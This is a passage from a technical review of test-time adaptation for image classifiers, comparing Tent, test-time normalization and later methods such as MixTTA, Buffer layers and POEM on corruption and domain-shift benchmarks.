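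This experiment used the entropy loss, so the loss can't explain why the larger update worked. It may have worked because the classifier was frozen. In the corruption experiments, Wang and colleagues updated either all the weights, including the classifier, or only the last layer, and neither worked well for long. On VisDA-C they froze the classifier. No experiment in the paper separates the effect of freezing it from the effect of the dataset, but an operator who wants to update more than the scales and shifts has some reason to keep the last layer fixed.

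Vision transformers provide another exception. Rusak and colleagues adapted ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, with DINO, the same loss that had trained its features. DINO needs no labels because one copy of the network learns to reproduce the output of another copy, the teacher. The loss is therefore a form of training on soft pseudo-labels.

| Updated part of ViT-S/16 | mCE on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|
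| None | 62.3% |
| Affine layers | 51.8% |
| Bottleneck layers | 46.8% |
| Linear layers | 45.2% |
| All weights | 43.5% |

The ranking is the reverse of the one for ResNet-50. The two networks have similar numbers of parameters, so size alone doesn't explain the reversal. But the architecture and the loss both changed, and this experiment used DINO's loss, not entropy. A transformer that benefits from updating all its weights with DINO's loss might not benefit from doing so under Tent, where a confident wrong prediction has a low loss.

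For convolutional networks, which parameters to update may depend on network size. Rusak and colleagues mention that full adaptation also works on smaller networks such as ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues had expected an interaction of this kind. They describe the problem as finding parameters that are both expressive and reliable, and say the right choice may depend on the loss.

### What a scale and a shift cannot change

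If a layer has C channels, its scales form a C by C matrix with γ on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Each output channel therefore depends on only one input channel. Suppose two channels have the values a and b on a clean picture, and a corruption leaks half of the second into the first, so that the layer receives

x₁ = a + 0.5b and x₂ = b.

The layer would have to compute x₁ − 0.5x₂ to recover a. Scaling and shifting the first channel gives γ₁(a + 0.5b) + β₁. The only way to remove b from this is to set γ₁ to zero, which also removes a.

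The next convolution does mix channels, using frozen weights, and scales can change that mixture to a limited extent. Suppose one of its outputs on a clean picture is the sum of the two channels, a + b. Setting the second channel's scale to 0.5 and leaving the first at 1 repairs this output, because a + 0.5b + 0.5b = a + b (ignoring the activation function). If another output is the difference, a − b, the same scales give a + 0.5b − 0.5b = a, which is wrong. Repairing it would require a scale of 1.5 on the second channel. The same scale multiplies every frozen weight applied to its channel, so one setting can't correct both outputs.

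A similar restriction applies at the classifier, which Tent freezes. Suppose a picture's score for car is its first feature and its score for bus is its second. The boundary between the classes is then the line where the two features are equal, and adaptation can't move it. In clear weather, a picture of a bus has features 2 and 3. If fog lowers the second feature to 1, the model labels the bus a car.

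When fog lowers that feature by 2 in every picture, raising a shift by 2 corrects them all. But if fog affects only the buses, the same shift also moves a car picture's feature values from 3 and 2 to 3 and 4, across the boundary. The model would need to treat the two classes differently, which a shift shared by all pictures can't do. The fixed boundary also contributes to single-class collapse, since shared updates can move most of a batch to one side of it.

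### Adding a limited mixture of channels

*MixTTA* (Jung, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested whether real corruptions disturb the relations between channels by comparing the covariance matrices of a vision transformer's features on clean images and on images with Gaussian noise. The difference grew with noise severity and was largest in the early layers. The paper concludes that per-channel updates can't repair the damage. But this comparison doesn't fully isolate changes in the relations between channels, because a covariance matrix also changes when a corruption only doubles the values in one channel, which a scale of 0.5 would undo.

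Their remedy, MixTTA, adds a small mixing term to the usual scale and shift. For the vector of standardized channels x̂, the layer computes

y = γ x̂ + (AB)ᵀ x̂ + β,

where A has C rows and r columns, and B has r rows and C columns. With r = 4, the product AB can mix all the channels but only through four combinations of them. A full matrix for a layer with 768 channels would have 589,824 entries, whereas A and B have 6,144 together. B starts at zero, so at first the layer behaves as it does under Tent.

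Jung and colleagues constrain the new term in two ways. Before each forward pass, they adjust B so that the diagonal of AB is zero, which leaves all per-channel scaling to γ. At each update, they also remove 90% of the gradient along the strongest direction. Without this second correction, the four combinations can shrink to one, because the gradient for A contains B and the gradient for B contains A, so a direction that becomes strong in one matrix also grows in the other.

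They added MixTTA to Tent and four of its successors, EATA, SAR, DeYO and ReCAP. EATA skips uncertain and redundant inputs. SAR filters out inputs with large, noisy gradients and seeks flat minima of the entropy. DeYO also checks whether a prediction depends on the shape of the object, and ReCAP replaces entropy with a measure of confidence over a region. The table gives their accuracies on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, with online updates.

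| Method | ViT-Base | ViT-Base with MixTTA | ResNet with group norm. | ResNet with MixTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.6% | – | 31.4% | – |
| Tent | 51.2% | 55.2% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| EATA | 61.7% | 63.5% | 45.5% | 46.2% |
| SAR | 56.7% | 57.2% | 37.2% | 37.5% |
| DeYO | 63.8% | 65.6% | 45.3% | 44.4% |
| ReCAP | 64.0% | 64.9% | 46.8% | 47.9% |

Nearly all of Tent's gain from the added term on the transformer comes from two corruptions. On snow, Tent reached an accuracy of only 18.1% without the term but 57.2% with it. On frost, Tent alone had fallen to 21.2%, below the source model's 26.6%, and adding the term brought it to 41.6%. Over the other 13 corruptions the average gain is only about 0.1 points, and accuracy fell by about 4 points on both shot and impulse noise. For Tent, then, the added term mostly prevented failures. If it mainly repaired mixed-up channels, the gain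 should be more evenly spread, particularly over the noise corruptions that motivated the method. The gains for EATA and DeYO on the transformer are smaller but occur on most corruptions, which fits the channel-repair explanation better.

On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the ImageNet classes, the transformer's accuracy was 18.2% without adaptation, 8.8% with Tent, and 34.3% with both Tent and MixTTA. On the ResNet, however, MixTTA lowered DeYO's accuracy in fog from 56.3% to 20.2%, and it lowered Tent's accuracy from 14.1% to 10.5% when all 15 corruptions occurred in one stream.

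The strongest support for the original argument comes from varying r. With Tent on the transformer, accuracy rose from 53.7% at r = 1 to 55.2% at r = 4, then fell to 54.6% at r = 16. When a full matrix replaced the scales, allowing unrestricted mixing, accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. The other four methods failed in the same way. Jung and colleagues give only one learning rate for this setting, 0.001, so the full matrix might have worked with a smaller one.

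MixTTA adds little overhead. DeYO took 496 seconds to process 50,000 images with it and 477 without. Jung and colleagues report that it raises the number of trained parameters from 27,648 to 46,080, an increase of 18,432, but the five modules they describe would add 30,720.

### Adding new layers

*Buffer layers for Test-Time Adaptation* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2025) freezes all the original parameters, including the scales and shifts, and trains only new convolutions inserted in parallel with the existing ones. Each Buffer layer applies a 1×1 convolution and a 3×3 convolution, multiplies the result by a learned coefficient and adds it to the original activations. Because convolutions combine channels, the layer can make corrections that scales and shifts can't. Unlike the modules added in EcoTTA, it needs no preparation on source data.

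Kim and colleagues kept Tent's loss and changed only which parameters to update. The table gives errors without adaptation and after updating the usual scales and shifts, the Buffer layers alone, or both.

| Data and network | Images per batch | No adaptation | Scales and shifts | Buffer layers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, WRN-28 | 2 | 43.5% | 82.6% | 37.1% | – |
| CIFAR-10-C, WRN-28 | 4 | 43.5% | 51.4% | 29.1% | – |
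| CIFAR-10-C, WRN-28 | 16 | 43.5% | 23.1% | 20.3% | – |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 2 | 82.0% | 96.3% | 93.1% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 4 | 82.0% | 78.9% | 81.1% | 78.7% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 16 | 82.0% | 63.6% | 71.0% | 63.5% |

The largest improvement is on CIFAR-10-C with two images per batch, where the error drops by 45 points, mainly because Tent does so badly there. The baseline that Kim and colleagues list as BN, which normally stands for test-time normalization, had an error of 32.9% in the same setting. This was lower than the error with the Buffer layers, so it would have been better not to train anything at this batch size. At 4 and 16 images per batch, the Buffer layers beat this baseline.

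The advantage is reversed on ImageNet-C with 16 images per batch, where updating Buffer layers alone was 7.4 points worse than updating scales and shifts. Updating both gained only 0.1 points over Tent. Kim and colleagues find that updating both generally helps more as batches grow, which they attribute to batch normalization becoming more reliable.

The Buffer layers paper also attributes the failures on small batches to batch normalization, but its results with group normalization point to another cause. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet with group normalization had an error of 72.8% without adaptation. With two images per batch, the error rose to 94.5% when Tent updated scales and shifts and to 94.2% when it updated Buffer layers. Group normalization computes statistics for each image separately, so noisy batch statistics can't be responsible. The gradient of the entropy over two images is also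 noisy, and batches of 2 produce eight times as many updates as batches of 16. Changing which parameters to update does not remove this problem.

The position of the Buffer layers made a large difference. On CIFAR-10-C with four images per batch, the error was 29.4% with the layers early in the network, 33.9% in the middle and 64.6% near the end. On CIFAR-100-C the errors were 48.0%, 80.2% and 98.4%. With 128 images per batch, early and middle positions were almost equal and late positions were again worse. Using early and middle positions together gave the lowest errors, 18.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 31.7% on CIFAR-100-C. The best starting value for the learned coefficient depends on the batch size, so Buffer layers add a setting that an operator has to choose without labels.

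### Updating only the early layers

Kim and colleagues conclude from these results that most distribution shifts change low-level properties of images, such as texture, more than their meaning. If so, updating the scale and shift parameters near the output may not help Tent. *POEM* (Yi, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that updating only the normalization layers in the early part of a network performs about as well as updating all of them.

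Jung and colleagues found that updating the later layers can even reduce accuracy. In their setup, DeYO and ReCAP train 27,648 parameters of ViT-Base, the number of scales and shifts in 9 of its 12 blocks. Extending the update to all 12 blocks, or 36,864 parameters, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 63.8% to 62.1% for DeYO and from 64.0% to 62.4% for ReCAP. The drop seems to come from the position of the added parameters, since they are also scales and shifts and increase the total by only a third.

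Yi and colleagues note that SAR and DeYO save little computing time by not updating the later layers. The backward pass still has to go through those layers. Leaving them unchanged helps stability because it keeps their output close to what the frozen classifier was trained on.

Yi and colleagues designed POEM to be both stable and flexible. It copies the upper part of the network, keeps the original upper part frozen, adapts the copy's scales and shifts, and averages the two sets of predictions. On ImageNet-C with ViT-Base, POEM reached an accuracy of 66.2%, compared with 51.0% for Tent and 63.0% for EATA, the best of the other methods in that test. The copied branch accounts for only part of this gain, because POEM also predicts each batch again after an update and trains on inputs whose entropy has newly fallen below a threshold. When Yi and colleagues added the two components separately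 to existing methods, selecting inputs this way helped more than the copied branch.

Kim et al. and Jung et al. tested which layers to update only on artificially corrupted photographs. On VisDA-C, where a model trained on renderings is tested on real scenes, updating every layer up to the classifier was 6 points better than updating scales and shifts throughout the network. The advantage of early layers may therefore be specific to distribution shifts such as noise, blur and weather, which change an image's surface appearance but not its objects.

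## Results on corruption and domain-shift benchmarks

Wang and colleagues tested Tent on corrupted photographs, on digits, and on real photographs with a model trained on computer renderings. They compared it with methods that use the source data or change the original training. Tent often had lower error than these methods on shifts in appearance such as noise or blur. On some other shifts it didn't help, and on one it made the model clearly worse.

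### Corrupted photographs

For CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, Wang and colleagues used a 26-layer residual network and the most severe level of each corruption. Each method adapted offline, updating the model on the whole test set before predicting its labels, as domain adaptation normally does.

| Method | Use of source data | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 40.8% | 67.2% |
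| Adversarial domain adaptation | together with test data | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Self-supervised domain adaptation | together with test data | 16.7% | 47.0% |
| Test-time training | before deployment | 17.5% | 45.0% |
| Test-time normalization | none | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Pseudo-labeling | none | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Tent | none | 14.3% | 37.3% |

Adversarial domain adaptation trains a second classifier to tell source images from target images and trains the network to produce features that make this classifier fail. Self-supervised domain adaptation trains the network on side tasks, such as recognizing rotations, in both domains. Pseudo-labeling treats predictions above a confidence threshold as correct labels.

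Tent had the lowest error on both datasets, although recomputing the normalization statistics alone accounts for most of the drop in error. Its lead over adversarial domain adaptation on CIFAR-100-C is 1.6 points, and better tuning of the competing methods might have changed the order. Rusak and colleagues later trained a self-supervised domain adaptation model with the settings its developers recommend. Its average accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 was 82.6%, compared with 96.5% for an ordinary network of the same design, and they concluded that the model needed more tuning.

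Test-time training has also improved since then. TTT+++ replaces the rotation task with one in which the network learns to match altered copies of the same image. On CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-50, Rusak and colleagues list an error of 9.8% for TTT+++ and 12.4% for their own tuned entropy minimization, even though TTT+++ started from a less accurate source model. Entropy minimization did beat the original rotation task on the most severe level of ImageNet-C with a ResNet-18, with an error of 62.8% compared with 66.3%. Someone who controls the original training may therefore do better with a good side task than with Tent.

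On ImageNet-C, test-time adaptation was compared with robust training, which prepares a network for corrupted images in advance. Without adaptation, ResNet-50 has an error of about 61%, averaged over all five severity levels.

| Method | Change to training | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | mixtures of altered copies of each image | 51.7% |
| Adversarial noise training | noise generated to fool the classifier | 50.2% |
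| Test-time normalization | none | 49.9% |
| Adversarial noise training with stylized images | generated noise and images in altered styles | 47.4% |
| Tent, online | none | 44.0% |
| Tent, offline | none | 42.3% |

Tent had lower error than adversarial noise training on every type of corruption except noise, which that method trains on. It also didn't raise the error on clean images. Robust training still has a practical advantage, because the trained network works on a single image and needs no gradient steps at test time.

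Entropy minimization could do better with this network than the 44.0% result. Rusak and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of passes on the four held-out corruptions and reached an mCE of 51.6%, compared with 53.5% for Tent as published.

Wang and colleagues also adapted two newer kinds of network on CIFAR-100-C without changing any settings. One uses self-attention, in which each position weighs information from other positions. The other, a deep equilibrium network, computes its features by solving for a fixed point instead of passing the input through a stack of separate layers.

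| Network | No adaptation | Test-time normalization | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention, pairwise | 55.3% | 39.7% | 36.7% |
| Self-attention, patchwise | 48.0% | 31.8% | 29.2% |
| Deep equilibrium | 53.3% | 44.9% | 41.7% |

The gradient steps lowered the error by about 3 points in each case. All three networks could use test-time normalization, so the results provide little evidence about networks without batch normalization.

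### Digits and rendered objects

In the digit experiments, the source model was trained on SVHN, a set of color photographs of house numbers. The targets were three sets of handwritten digits: MNIST, USPS, and MNIST-M, which places MNIST digits on colored backgrounds. Adaptation was again offline.

| Method | Passes over the data | MNIST | MNIST-M | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 18.2% | 39.7% | 19.3% |
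| Adversarial domain adaptation | 10, source and target | 15.0% | 33.4% | 18.9% |
| Self-supervised domain adaptation | 10, source and target | 11.1% | 22.2% | 18.4% |
| Test-time normalization | 1, target | 15.7% | 39.7% | 18.0% |
| Tent | 1, target | 10.0% | 37.0% | 16.3% |
| Tent | 10, target | 8.2% | 36.8% | 14.4% |

With one pass, Tent had lower error than both domain adaptation methods on MNIST and USPS, and on MNIST it used about 80 times less computation. On MNIST-M it had much higher error than the self-supervised method, and nine more passes lowered its error by only 0.2 points. The colored backgrounds in MNIST-M vary from image to image, so one set of scales and shifts probably can't remove them.

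The best known result on MNIST was an error of 0.6%, from the domain adaptation method DIRT-T. Tent reached 6.5% after 100 passes. Wang and colleagues left DIRT-T out of their table because it uses a different network and labeled target data for tuning.

Tent reduced the error on VisDA-C from 56.1% to 45.6%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SHOT and other offline methods can reach a lower error with more computation and tuning.

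Rusak and colleagues question whether domain adaptation and entropy minimization should be treated as alternatives, since entropy minimization can be applied to a model that has already undergone domain adaptation. For a network trained on MNIST and MNIST-M together by adversarial domain adaptation, entropy minimization reduced the error rate on MNIST-M from 11.4% to 5.1%. Adding entropy minimization brought no meaningful gain when the domain adaptation method already trained on its own predictions, even though Rusak and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best learning rate and number of passes.

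### Shifts on which adaptation failed

When Wang and colleagues reversed the first digit experiment and adapted a model from MNIST to SVHN, Tent increased the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, where chance is 90%. Two methods that use source data had lower but still substantial errors on the same shift, 38.7% for self-supervised domain adaptation and 45.5% for DIRT-T. In experiments by Rusak and colleagues, a domain adaptation method based on self-training classified 31% to 42% of SVHN images correctly in four general configurations, and 97% with augmentations designed for SVHN. Adding entropy minimization afterwards changed these accuracies by at most 2 percentage points. These results indicate that the designed augmentations supplied information about house-number photographs that the model's own predictions couldn't.

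Wang and colleagues found that Tent also failed to reduce errors on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, two test sets that look ordinary. Researchers built them by repeating the procedures that had produced CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but classifiers make more errors on the new sets, so some shift exists. In their survey of online methods, Wang, Luo and colleagues tested a vision transformer on CIFAR-10.1 with 16 images per batch. Most of the methods they tested had about the same error as the unadapted model.

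Rusak and colleagues had one large success and two failures on WILDS, a collection of tasks with shifts from actual applications. In Camelyon17, the task is to detect whether a patch of tissue contains a tumor, and the test images come from a different hospital than the training images. In RxRx1, the task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in a microscope image received. In FMoW, the task is to classify the type of building or land use in a satellite image, using 62 classes.

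| Task | What defines a domain | No adaptation | Test-time normalization | Entropy minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | hospital | 63.1% | 88.0% | 91.6% |
| RxRx1 | batch of experiments | 29.7% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| FMoW | year and world region | 52.9% | 51.8% | 52.2% |

These figures are test-set accuracies. Rusak and colleagues chose the learning rate and number of passes by accuracy on labeled validation data from other domains, so an operator without labels should expect worse results. Their first experiments on two other WILDS tasks, PovertyMap and iWildCam, also showed no improvement.

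### Shared and mixed shifts

Rusak and colleagues suspect that adaptation failed on RxRx1 and FMoW because the test data mix many domains, with few images from each. The fog example from the first section shows how this could happen. There, a channel has mean 10 and standard deviation 4 on clear images, and mean 16 and standard deviation 2 on foggy ones. A batch that is half clear and half foggy has mean 13 and standard deviation √19, or about 4.4. Normalizing with these values gives the foggy images a mean of about 0.7 and the clear ones about −0.7. Neither group has the mean of 0 that the network was trained with, and a single scale and shift per channel can't correct both. The clear images are also worse off than with the stored statistics, which would have given them a mean of 0.

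The same reasoning may explain the results on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. If the new images differ from the old ones in the objects and views that people selected, they share no change in appearance for the normalization layers to undo.

The WILDS results fit this explanation but don't isolate it, because the three tasks also differ in number of classes and initial accuracy. Part of the gain on Camelyon17 is unrelated to the change of hospital, since test-time normalization raised accuracy from 81.4% to 97.8% even on validation images from the training distribution. The stored statistics apparently didn't suit those images either.

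A cleaner comparison comes from audio, where researchers have also used entropy minimization for speech recognition. *AdaKWS* (Xiao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) studied keyword spotting, the task of recognizing a short command such as the one that wakes a smart speaker. The researchers adapted a small convolutional network to one-second recordings of 35 words with added noise. Under the strongest Gaussian noise in their results, accuracy rose from 41.3% without adaptation to 67.4% with test-time normalization and 68.6% with Tent. They then added recorded sounds from five categories (animals, nature, cities, people and homes) as noise, first one category at a time and then all together. At −10 decibels, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech, mixing the categories hurt Tent far more than it hurt test-time normalization or the unadapted model.

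| Method | Average over the five separate tests | All five categories together |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 45.8% | 45.7% |
| Test-time normalization | 55.3% | 54.6% |
| Tent | 55.9% | 49.8% |

The words, network and noise level were the same in both columns. Mixing lowered accuracy by less than a point when only the statistics were recomputed, so most of Tent's loss must come from the gradient steps. When the noise had a tenth of the speech's power, the loss nearly disappeared, and Tent reached 80.1% on the mixture compared with 80.2% for test-time normalization. Mixed noise seems to do the most damage when it is also strong enough to cause many wrong predictions. Xiao and colleagues' method, AdaKWS, adapts only to recordings whose predictions have low entropy and depend on identifiable parts of the sound. It reached 55.0% on the mixture at −10 decibels, barely above test-time normalization.

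### Accuracy before adaptation

Tent's failure when adapting from MNIST to SVHN needs another explanation, because all SVHN images come from one kind of source. Entropy minimization strengthens the model's existing predictions, and the MNIST model was wrong on 71.3% of SVHN images before adaptation. Tent worked in the other direction, where the SVHN model was initially wrong on 18.2% of MNIST images.

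In their survey, Wang, Luo and colleagues tested Tent on one corruption at a time, resetting the model after each. They adapted a vision transformer on CIFAR-100-C at the highest severity, with 16 images per batch. Tent raised the average error over the 15 corruptions from 41.9% to 44.2%. The error rose by 11 to 26 points on all five corruptions with a starting error above 60% (three kinds of noise, glass blur and contrast). The other ten started below 40%, and Tent reduced the error on nine of them. On defocus blur, for example, it fell from 32.0% to 16.3%.

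The same pattern appeared on ImageNet-C, at a different error level. Tent improved only the three corruptions with a starting error below 50%, and the average error rose from 63.2% to 77.7%. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the average error fell to 55.1%. A high starting error therefore doesn't rule out adaptation, but it makes large steps more likely to increase the error.

Tent worked in the original CIFAR-100-C experiment even though the source model had an error of 67.2%. That network had batch normalization, and recomputing the statistics reduces its error to 42.6% without any gradient step, so the first gradients came from a model that was right more often than wrong. A vision transformer has no stored statistics to replace, so its first gradients come from the original, bad predictions.

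No fixed threshold determines whether adaptation succeeds. Rusak and colleagues built ImageNet-D by matching 164 classes of DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, to ImageNet classes. They adapted ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-L2, a far larger network trained on 300 million additional images.

| Style | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | EfficientNet-L2, before | EfficientNet-L2, after |
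|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 40.1% | 38.4% | 29.2% | 28.7% |
| Painting | 65.1% | 59.2% | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| Clipart | 76.0% | 65.1% | 45.0% | 39.8% |
| Sketch | 82.0% | 75.8% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| Infograph | 89.6% | 85.8% | 77.9% | 91.3% |
| Quickdraw | 99.2% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 99.4% |

On infographics, entropy minimization lowered the error of ResNet-50, which started at 89.6%, but greatly raised the error of a network that had started with a lower one. Rusak and colleagues attribute the failures on infographics and quick drawings to poor initial predictions, but that can't be the whole reason, because ResNet-50 had the worse initial predictions and still improved.

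The kind of error may matter as much as the number of errors. Rusak and colleagues found that ResNet-50 often mislabeled clipart as "comic book", infographics as "website" and sketches as "envelope". These labels describe the style of the picture rather than the object in it. If the model favors one such label across a whole stream, lowering the entropy can strengthen that bias for every image. Still, clipart improved by 11 points, so the correct classes must have kept enough influence there. An operator can look for this kind of error without true labels by checking whether a few classes dominate the predictions.

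ImageNet-A consists of real photographs selected because ResNet-50 misclassifies them, so the network's accuracy on it is 0%. Robust pseudo-labeling raised that accuracy to 0.13%, about the level of random guessing.

### The benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Tent's records from 2020 have since been beaten. Within a year, Rusak and colleagues beat its ImageNet-C record by adapting EfficientNet-L2 with robust pseudo-labeling. Their average error over the five severity levels was 17.1%, compared with Tent's 44.0%. Most of that difference comes from the network. EfficientNet-L2 had an mCE of 28.3% before adaptation, while ResNet-50 had 51.6% after adaptation.

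Tent now serves mainly as a baseline, often under harder conditions than the original ones. The 2026 survey by Maharana and colleagues uses a continual protocol in which the 15 corruptions follow one another at the highest severity, and the model predicts each batch once as it arrives, without being reset between corruptions. The survey compiles its figures from earlier publications instead of rerunning the methods, so small differences between rows are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

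| Method | CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet-28 | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5% | 82.0% |
| Test-time normalization | 20.4% | 65.2% |
| Tent | 20.7% | 62.5% |
| EATA | 17.8% | 58.8% |
| SAR | 20.3% | 57.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.2% | 56.2% |
| PALM | 15.5% | 55.2% |
| RMT | 13.9% | 54.8% |

Tent's errors here are higher than the 14.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 44.0% on ImageNet-C in the original paper because the test conditions differ. The CIFAR-10-C result here uses a different network, adapted in a single online pass without resets, and the ImageNet-C result covers only the highest of the five severity levels.

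RMT, the best method on the convolutional networks, combines entropy minimization with a slowly changing copy of the model that acts as a teacher. It also replays a small amount of source data, so it isn't fully test-time adaptation. PALM, which selects the parameters to update, needs only the source model and comes within half a point of RMT on ImageNet-C. Under this protocol, an operator without source data can expect about 7 points less error with PALM than with Tent.

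Vision transformers now have the lowest errors. The lowest error in the survey on CIFAR-10-C is 12.6%, from Continual-MAE, which hides uncertain parts of an image and trains the model to reconstruct their features. On ImageNet-C, POEM has 66.2% accuracy with ViT-Base, or 33.8% error. These two results come from different source models than the convolutional ones in the table, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement is due to the adaptation method.

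Maharana and colleagues warn against using any of these results to predict how a deployed system will perform. The benchmarks use a fixed list of corruptions in a fixed order, each at its highest severity, and contain only classes the model was trained on. Real shifts can combine several changes, including changes in class frequency. RMT's strong results also depend partly on the standard batches of 200 well-mixed images, which aren't available in many applications.

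## How much of the gain comes from recomputed statistics

Tent's gain over the source model combines the effects of recomputing the normalization statistics and of updating the scales and shifts to minimize entropy. Separating the two effects requires four versions of the model, using either stored or batch statistics, each with and without the entropy updates. Wang and colleagues report CIFAR-10-C error for three of them.

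| | Without entropy steps | With entropy steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stored statistics | source model, 40.8% | no figure published |
| Batch statistics | test-time normalization, 17.3% | Tent, 14.3% |

Recomputed statistics account for 23.5 of the 26.5 points by which Tent lowers the source model's error. Test-time normalization, which recomputes the statistics without computing a gradient, reaches 17.3% error. Entropy minimization lowers the error by another 3.0 points, but it takes more compute because it needs a backward pass.

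The 3.0-point gain from the entropy steps was measured after the statistics had changed, and the steps could have a different effect on a model with stored statistics. If they lowered that model's error from 40.8% to 30%, for example, they would gain 10.8 points on their own, and much of that would overlap with the gain from new statistics. Wang and colleagues reported only that entropy steps with stored statistics did worse than Tent. Rusak and colleagues give figures for one network, EfficientNet-L2, where entropy steps with stored statistics lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C from 28.9% to 23.0%. Rusak and colleagues didn't try new statistics on this network, so its results can't be used to compare the two effects.

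### Test-time normalization as a baseline

In 2020, several groups borrowed an idea from domain adaptation and recomputed normalization statistics on corrupted images. Nado and colleagues studied this method under the name "prediction-time batch normalization". *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) also reports a significant improvement without retraining. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues tested 25 pretrained ImageNet networks in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020). The mean corruption error (mCE) fell in every family of networks, typically by about 10 points, and fell from 76.7% to 62.2% for ResNet-50.

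Their method can also mix stored and new statistics. With n test images, it uses

μ = [N μ(s) + n μ(t)] / (N + n) and σ² = [N σ²(s) + n σ²(t)] / (N + n),

where s marks the stored values and t those of the test images. N sets how many images the stored statistics count for. N = 0 uses only the test batch, as Tent does, and a very large N gives back the source model.

In the fog example from the first section, a channel has a stored mean of 10 and standard deviation of 4, and fog changes these to 16 and 2. With N = 16 and a batch of 8 foggy images, the formula gives a mean of 12 and a variance of 12. The normalized foggy values then have a mean of 1.15 and a standard deviation of 0.58, compared with 1.5 and 0.5 under the stored statistics. With a batch of 64, the normalized mean falls to 0.47 and the standard deviation rises to 0.79, closer to the 0 and 1 that the next layer was trained on.

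Mixing matters most for small batches. With N = 0, ResNet-50 needed batches of about 8 images to beat the source model, and its mCE leveled off at 16 to 32 images. With mixed statistics, a single image lowered the mCE to 71.4%. Schneider and colleagues suggest an N between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images. For such batches, the mixed version is a better baseline for Tent, since test-time normalization with N = 0 would be a weak one.

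### The division on three benchmarks

The CIFAR figures below come from Wang and colleagues, and the ImageNet-C figures, which are mCE values for ResNet-50, from Rusak and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Source model | Test-time normalization | Tent | Gain from statistics | Gain from entropy steps | Entropy steps' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% | 23.5 | 3.0 | 11.3% |
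| CIFAR-100-C | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% | 24.6 | 5.3 | 17.7% |
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 76.7% | 62.2% | 53.5% | 14.5 | 8.7 | 37.5% |

Recomputed statistics account for most of the gain on all three benchmarks, but the entropy steps' share more than triples from the first row to the last. Much of this increase occurs because the recomputed statistics help less on ImageNet-C. The entropy steps remove 17% of the error that remains after test-time normalization on CIFAR-10-C, 12% on CIFAR-100-C and 14% on ImageNet-C, so by this measure they are about equally effective on the three benchmarks.

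Rusak and colleagues reached an mCE of 51.6% on ImageNet-C by tuning, which raises the entropy steps' share of the gain to 42%.

Wang and colleagues state that Tent improves on test-time normalization by 18% on ImageNet-C. However, the error rates they report for online adaptation, 49.9% for test-time normalization and 44.0% for Tent, give a relative improvement of 12%.

### Other networks and other shifts

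On other data, the entropy steps often account for more than half of the gain. In the next table, the digit results are from Wang and colleagues, who used one pass over the data, and the rest are from Rusak and colleagues. The paintings, clipart and real photographs are from ImageNet-D.

| Data and network | Source model | New statistics | New statistics and entropy steps | Entropy steps' share |
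|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet-28 | 26.5% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet-40 trained with AugMix | 11.2% | 10.8% | 8.5% | 85% |
| House numbers to MNIST | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% | 70% |
| House numbers to USPS | 19.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 57% |
| Clipart, ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47% |
| Paintings, ResNet-50 | 65.1% | 63.5% | 59.2% | 73% |
| Real photographs, ResNet-50 | 40.1% | 41.1% | 38.4% | all |

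On the real photographs, recomputing the statistics raised the error by a percentage point, but the entropy steps lowered it by more than that. On MNIST-M, the whole gain also came from the entropy steps.

The type of shift probably explains part of this variation. Schneider and colleagues point out that normalization can completely remove a shift only if it changes just the means and variances of the features. Noise applied to every image changes these statistics in a similar way throughout the batch. A painting also differs from a photograph in its lines, textures and composition, and a new mean and variance per channel can't undo those differences.

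Error was higher when the stored statistics were further from those of the corrupted images, both before and after the network received the new statistics. Replacing the statistics therefore doesn't repair all the damage from severe corruption, which leaves some errors for the entropy steps to correct.

The split also depends on how the network was trained. A network trained with AugMix probably has stored statistics that suit corrupted images better than an ordinary network's, so recomputing them adds less. The entropy steps gained only 2.3 points, and they account for 85% of the total gain mainly because the recomputed statistics contributed so little.

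### The 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C

An average over a benchmark can hide conditions in which adaptation does harm. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (August 2026), Guha Majumdar and Saha looked at each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. They adapted a pretrained WideResNet-28 with test-time normalization, Tent and their own version of EATA. Each method started every condition from a fresh copy of the source model and received the same 10,000 images in batches of 200. Tent used Adam at its original learning rate.

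| Method | Mean gain in accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Conditions below the source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time normalization | 12.17 | 9.40 to 15.10 | 7 of 75 |
| Tent | 13.29 | 10.28 to 16.29 | 6 of 75 |
| EATA | 12.25 | 9.41 to 15.21 | 7 of 75 |

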